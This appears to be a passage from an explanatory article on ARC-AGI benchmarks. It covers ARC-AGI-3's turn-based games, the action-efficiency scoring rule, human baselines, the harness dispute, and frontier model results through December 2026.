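But preparation can raise a private score only if it carries over to puzzles with new rules, and often it does not, as in Nguyen and Trinh's failed attempts with synthetic puzzles. The 2026 systems had to infer rules that reviewers had checked for overlap, and they did so more reliably than the average person. Scores over 90% on such puzzles are hard to explain unless the systems became much better at working out unfamiliar rules, at least for coloured grids.

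ARC Prize's own forecast also supports this. In late 2025, the organisation wrote that reaching 85% was mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still required new scientific ideas. Four teams then passed 85% within the contest's limits. Either some of them had new scientific ideas, or efficiency on this format was also more of an engineering problem than the organisers thought. Chen's method would help show which is true, particularly if someone ran the program without its ARC-specific training or operations.

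## 2026: ARC-AGI-3 and tests that count actions

A static puzzle gives the solver all its evidence at the start, and the solver can check any number of possible rules against that evidence without penalty. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, removes both advantages. It consists of small turn-based video games with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. The player can find out what a button does only by pressing it, and every press counts towards the score.

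Suppose the screen shows a red square, a blue square and some grey walls. Pressing "right" moves the red square, so the player probably controls it. But the goal could be to reach the blue square, to push it somewhere or to stay away from it. The player has to test these ideas by acting on them, and a wrong guess may waste a dozen moves.

ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives two main reasons for the change. One is that the organisers suspected knowledge overfitting on both earlier benchmarks. A model can write new static puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, until it has practised on millions. The other is that the designer of a static puzzle supplies the information and sets the goal, so the puzzle tests only whether a solver can work out a rule, not whether it knows how to look for information or choose a goal.

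### The 2025 preview

ARC Prize tried out the format in July 2025 with three public games and a 30-day contest on three hidden ones. In the public game ls20, the player moves around a map and must transform a symbol until it matches another object. In vc33, the player shifts volumes between objects until they reach set heights. The only feedback is whether a level is complete.

Each contest entry could run for eight hours at ten actions a second, which comes to 96,000 actions for each hidden game. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe an entry that used this allowance to explore systematically, with no language model and no training. It works as follows:

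1. Divide the screen into connected shapes of a single colour, and ignore any that look like a status bar. Otherwise, the counter of remaining steps would make every screen look new.
2. In games played by clicking, treat each shape as one possible button. Sort the shapes into five groups by size, form and colour, starting with those most likely to be buttons.
3. Perform a random untried action from the first group, and record which screen it leads to.
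4. If the current screen has no untried action in that group, take the shortest known route to a screen that has one.
5. When no reachable screen has one, add the next group and continue.

Because the program treats shapes as buttons, it has only 30 clicks to try on a screen with 30 shapes, rather than one for each of the 4,096 cells. It also avoids repeated work by storing the screens as a graph, in which each screen is a point and each action is an arrow to another point. If two routes lead to the same screen, the program explores onwards from it only once. Icecuber did much the same when it linked identical grids.

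The six games had 52 levels. Over five full-length runs, the explorer solved a median of 30, including 16 in the hidden games. In the official contest, it solved only 12 hidden levels because a bug made it repeat actions that reset the game.

Rudakov and colleagues also compared methods under a limit of 4,000 actions per game. The explorer solved ten hidden levels, a player that chose actions at random solved six, and a system in which GPT-4.1 wrote Python code to play the games solved five.

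The explorer struggled on levels with too many possible screens, which included those from the third onward in ls20 and from the sixth onward in ft09. A level with ten two-position switches would have 1,024 combinations, and one with 20 would have over a million.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the results of the official contest. Its provisional score compares the number of actions an agent used on each level with the number people needed.

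| Agent | Method | Hidden levels solved | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Graph of screens, with a small network to rank actions | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Rudakov and colleagues | Graph of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | GPT-4.1 writing code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

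The contest ranked entries by the number of levels they solved, which put the graph explorer, a search program, third. Fluxonian, a language model, solved fewer than half as many levels but scored more than twice as high when actions were counted, because it used less than a twentieth as many.

ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search".

### How the action score works

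The full benchmark has 135 games, each with at least six levels. The designers tested the games with random players and required that none finish a level after the first, even in a million steps. They also aimed for random play to succeed on a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of finishing the first level of ls20, which misses this target, but first levels are meant to be easy because they teach the controls.

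These checks deal only with blind play. The main defence against systematic search is the scoring rule, called Relative Human Action Efficiency. Let h be the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a the number the AI system used. The score for a completed level is then

min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and an unfinished level scores zero. A system that matches the baseline gets 100%, one that uses twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. The technical paper prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115% as the maximum.

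A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. The invented example below uses five levels to keep the arithmetic short.

| Level | Human baseline | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.64 |
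| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.54 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is about 30%. A second cap limits the game score to the weight of the completed levels divided by the total weight. Here, that is 10/15, so the system could not have scored above 66.7% however well it played the first four levels. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

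Under this rule, a program that explores at length scores close to zero. If people need 50 actions for a level and a search program needs 5,000, the program scores 0.01%. In practice, the program would not finish the level, because the organisers stop a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions.

### The human baseline

About ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before. The designers kept a game only if at least two players finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

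The baseline was originally the second-lowest human action count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important. On one level, players had to choose early without knowing which option was better, and a wrong choice put the lowest action count out of reach. If a couple of people guessed right, everyone else looked inefficient. In April 2026, the organisers changed the baseline to the median and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

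A typical person does not score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that "Humans score 100%". People finished the whole game in 145 (42%) of the 342 published sessions on the 25 public games. All ten players of r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 players of bp35 did. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the official scoring rule.

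momom2, an online commenter, called the comparison between people and AI "basically p-hacking", because the metric guarantees people a high score, punishes anything slightly worse and hides anything better. The first part of this is largely right. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, and 100% refers to the existence of solvers, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. But momom2's description of the score as nearly binary goes too far, since a player who uses 20% more actions than the baseline still gets 69%. A score of 100% is best understood as finishing every level about as efficiently as the median person who finished it, which is considerably better than an average tester does.

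### Hidden games that differ from the public ones

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The hidden games are harder and were designed with different mechanics, so practising on imitations of the public games should help less.

ARC-AGI-3's developers also tested whether its games were too similar. Two games probably shared too much if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. ARC-AGI-2's reviewers had also looked for shared programs, but the new test accounts for how much of the solution the games share.

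Scores on the public games are weak evidence of reasoning ability. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores, lists systems with 99% to 100% on the public games for as little as $400.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

The main scores on the semi-private games rose very quickly. The "standard harness" in the table is the software ARC Prize uses for every model. It shows the model the game, keeps the model's notes and submits its moves. The "provider adapter" does the same with memory features supplied by the model's developer.

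| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal, who also reports that Tufa Labs won the open-source contest with 72.56% on the fully private games. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

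Tufa Labs had also won the preview, with StochasticGoose, but completely changed its approach afterward. ARC Prize's account of the first milestone prize describes the team's June 2026 entry, in which a 27-billion-parameter language model writes and runs Python to study each game. The team found that hand-made tools lowered the model's performance and that it did better when it improvised its own.

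### The dispute over the harness

In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that two features of the standard harness made its models look worse than they were. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of its moves and brief visible notes, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 screens of 4,096 cells at one character per cell.

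OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with its reasoning preserved and with compaction, which replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize argues for a common harness because it compares all models under the same conditions. Its technical paper adds that a specialised harness can contain much of the intelligence that seems to come from the model. For example, a team at Duke University developed a harness on three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize also says that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep.

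The argument about specialised harnesses doesn't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games and are the ones ChatGPT uses. Preserving the model's reasoning also makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. Equal conditions are a better argument for the standard harness. The standard harness also separates the leading models, whereas the three scores listed with provider adapters are all above 97%. But it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a narrower skill than learning a new game.

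ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affected Astra's score with the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scored lower at low effort than with reasoning off, possibly because without private reasoning it put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept. The adapter also raised the score by about 61 points when reasoning was off. If Astra had no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, most of this gain must have come from better handling of the game's history.

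The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3%, even though the games were easier. Astra's 99.9% needed both the memory and a much better model.

### Searching the game or modelling it

Astra's scores can't come from the kind of search that did well in the preview. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Trying everything would have taken far more actions. Astra must have inferred most of the rules from a few observations, or guessed them from similar games.

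Astra's notes also suggest that it was modelling the games. In one game, s5i5, it recorded the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, the screen position that controlled each one, and the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. ARC Prize describes this as an algebraic shorthand that Astra made up while playing. The notes are more convincing than an explanation a model gives after solving a static puzzle, because Astra used them to choose later moves. But ARC Prize can't see Astra's private reasoning, so the notes may reflect only part of how it played.

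In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. For tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added combat rules, a model of how the patrols moved, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Such a script brings back some of the unpenalized checking that static puzzles allow. Each recorded screen, together with the action taken and the screen that followed, works like a demonstration pair. Retrodict, a system on the community leaderboard, must show that a proposed rule explains everything recorded so far before it takes another action. A solver that works this way could reject thousands of rules between two moves. But unlike an ARC-AGI-2 solver, it has to use actions to get each example and decide which ones to collect.

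A solver with an accurate model of the game can still use brute-force search. Suppose each turn allows four moves and a level takes 12 moves to finish. That gives about 16.8 million possible sequences, far too many to try in the game. A program that simulates the game and tests 10,000 sequences a second could go through all of them in 28 minutes, then play only the one that works, and the score would count just 12 actions. A low action count is therefore good evidence that the solver understood the game, but it doesn't show whether the solver planned its moves cleverly or by brute force.

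ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games. It now reports that leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do. If that pattern holds, counting actions still helps exclude brute-force programs, but it adds less to a count of completed levels when comparing leading models.

### What an action count leaves out

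The rules count only actions that affect the game, not reasoning, tool calls or internal retries, so a model can write any amount of text before each move. The organisers give models no tools in the standard test, but they can't see whether a company's service runs its own tools behind the interface. Cost figures reflect some of this uncounted work. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while people received roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

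The action count also leaves out practice before the test. The hidden games make it harder to prepare for particular mechanics, but a company could still train a model on large numbers of invented games. There is some evidence that such models can handle other games too. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended, though it did so in a different harness, by controlling a computer.

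The caps also make it hard to measure better-than-human efficiency. A system that used half as many actions as the human baseline on every level would score 100%, the same as one that matched the baseline.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed its use of symbolic models, which he had long argued for. But he wrote that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected problems with open-ended tasks outside games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

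### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas. In September, the organisers said they were also considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. ARC-AGI-3 can count actions because each level has a definite end. A test of invention will need another way to decide when a system has succeeded, and the organisers have not yet announced one.
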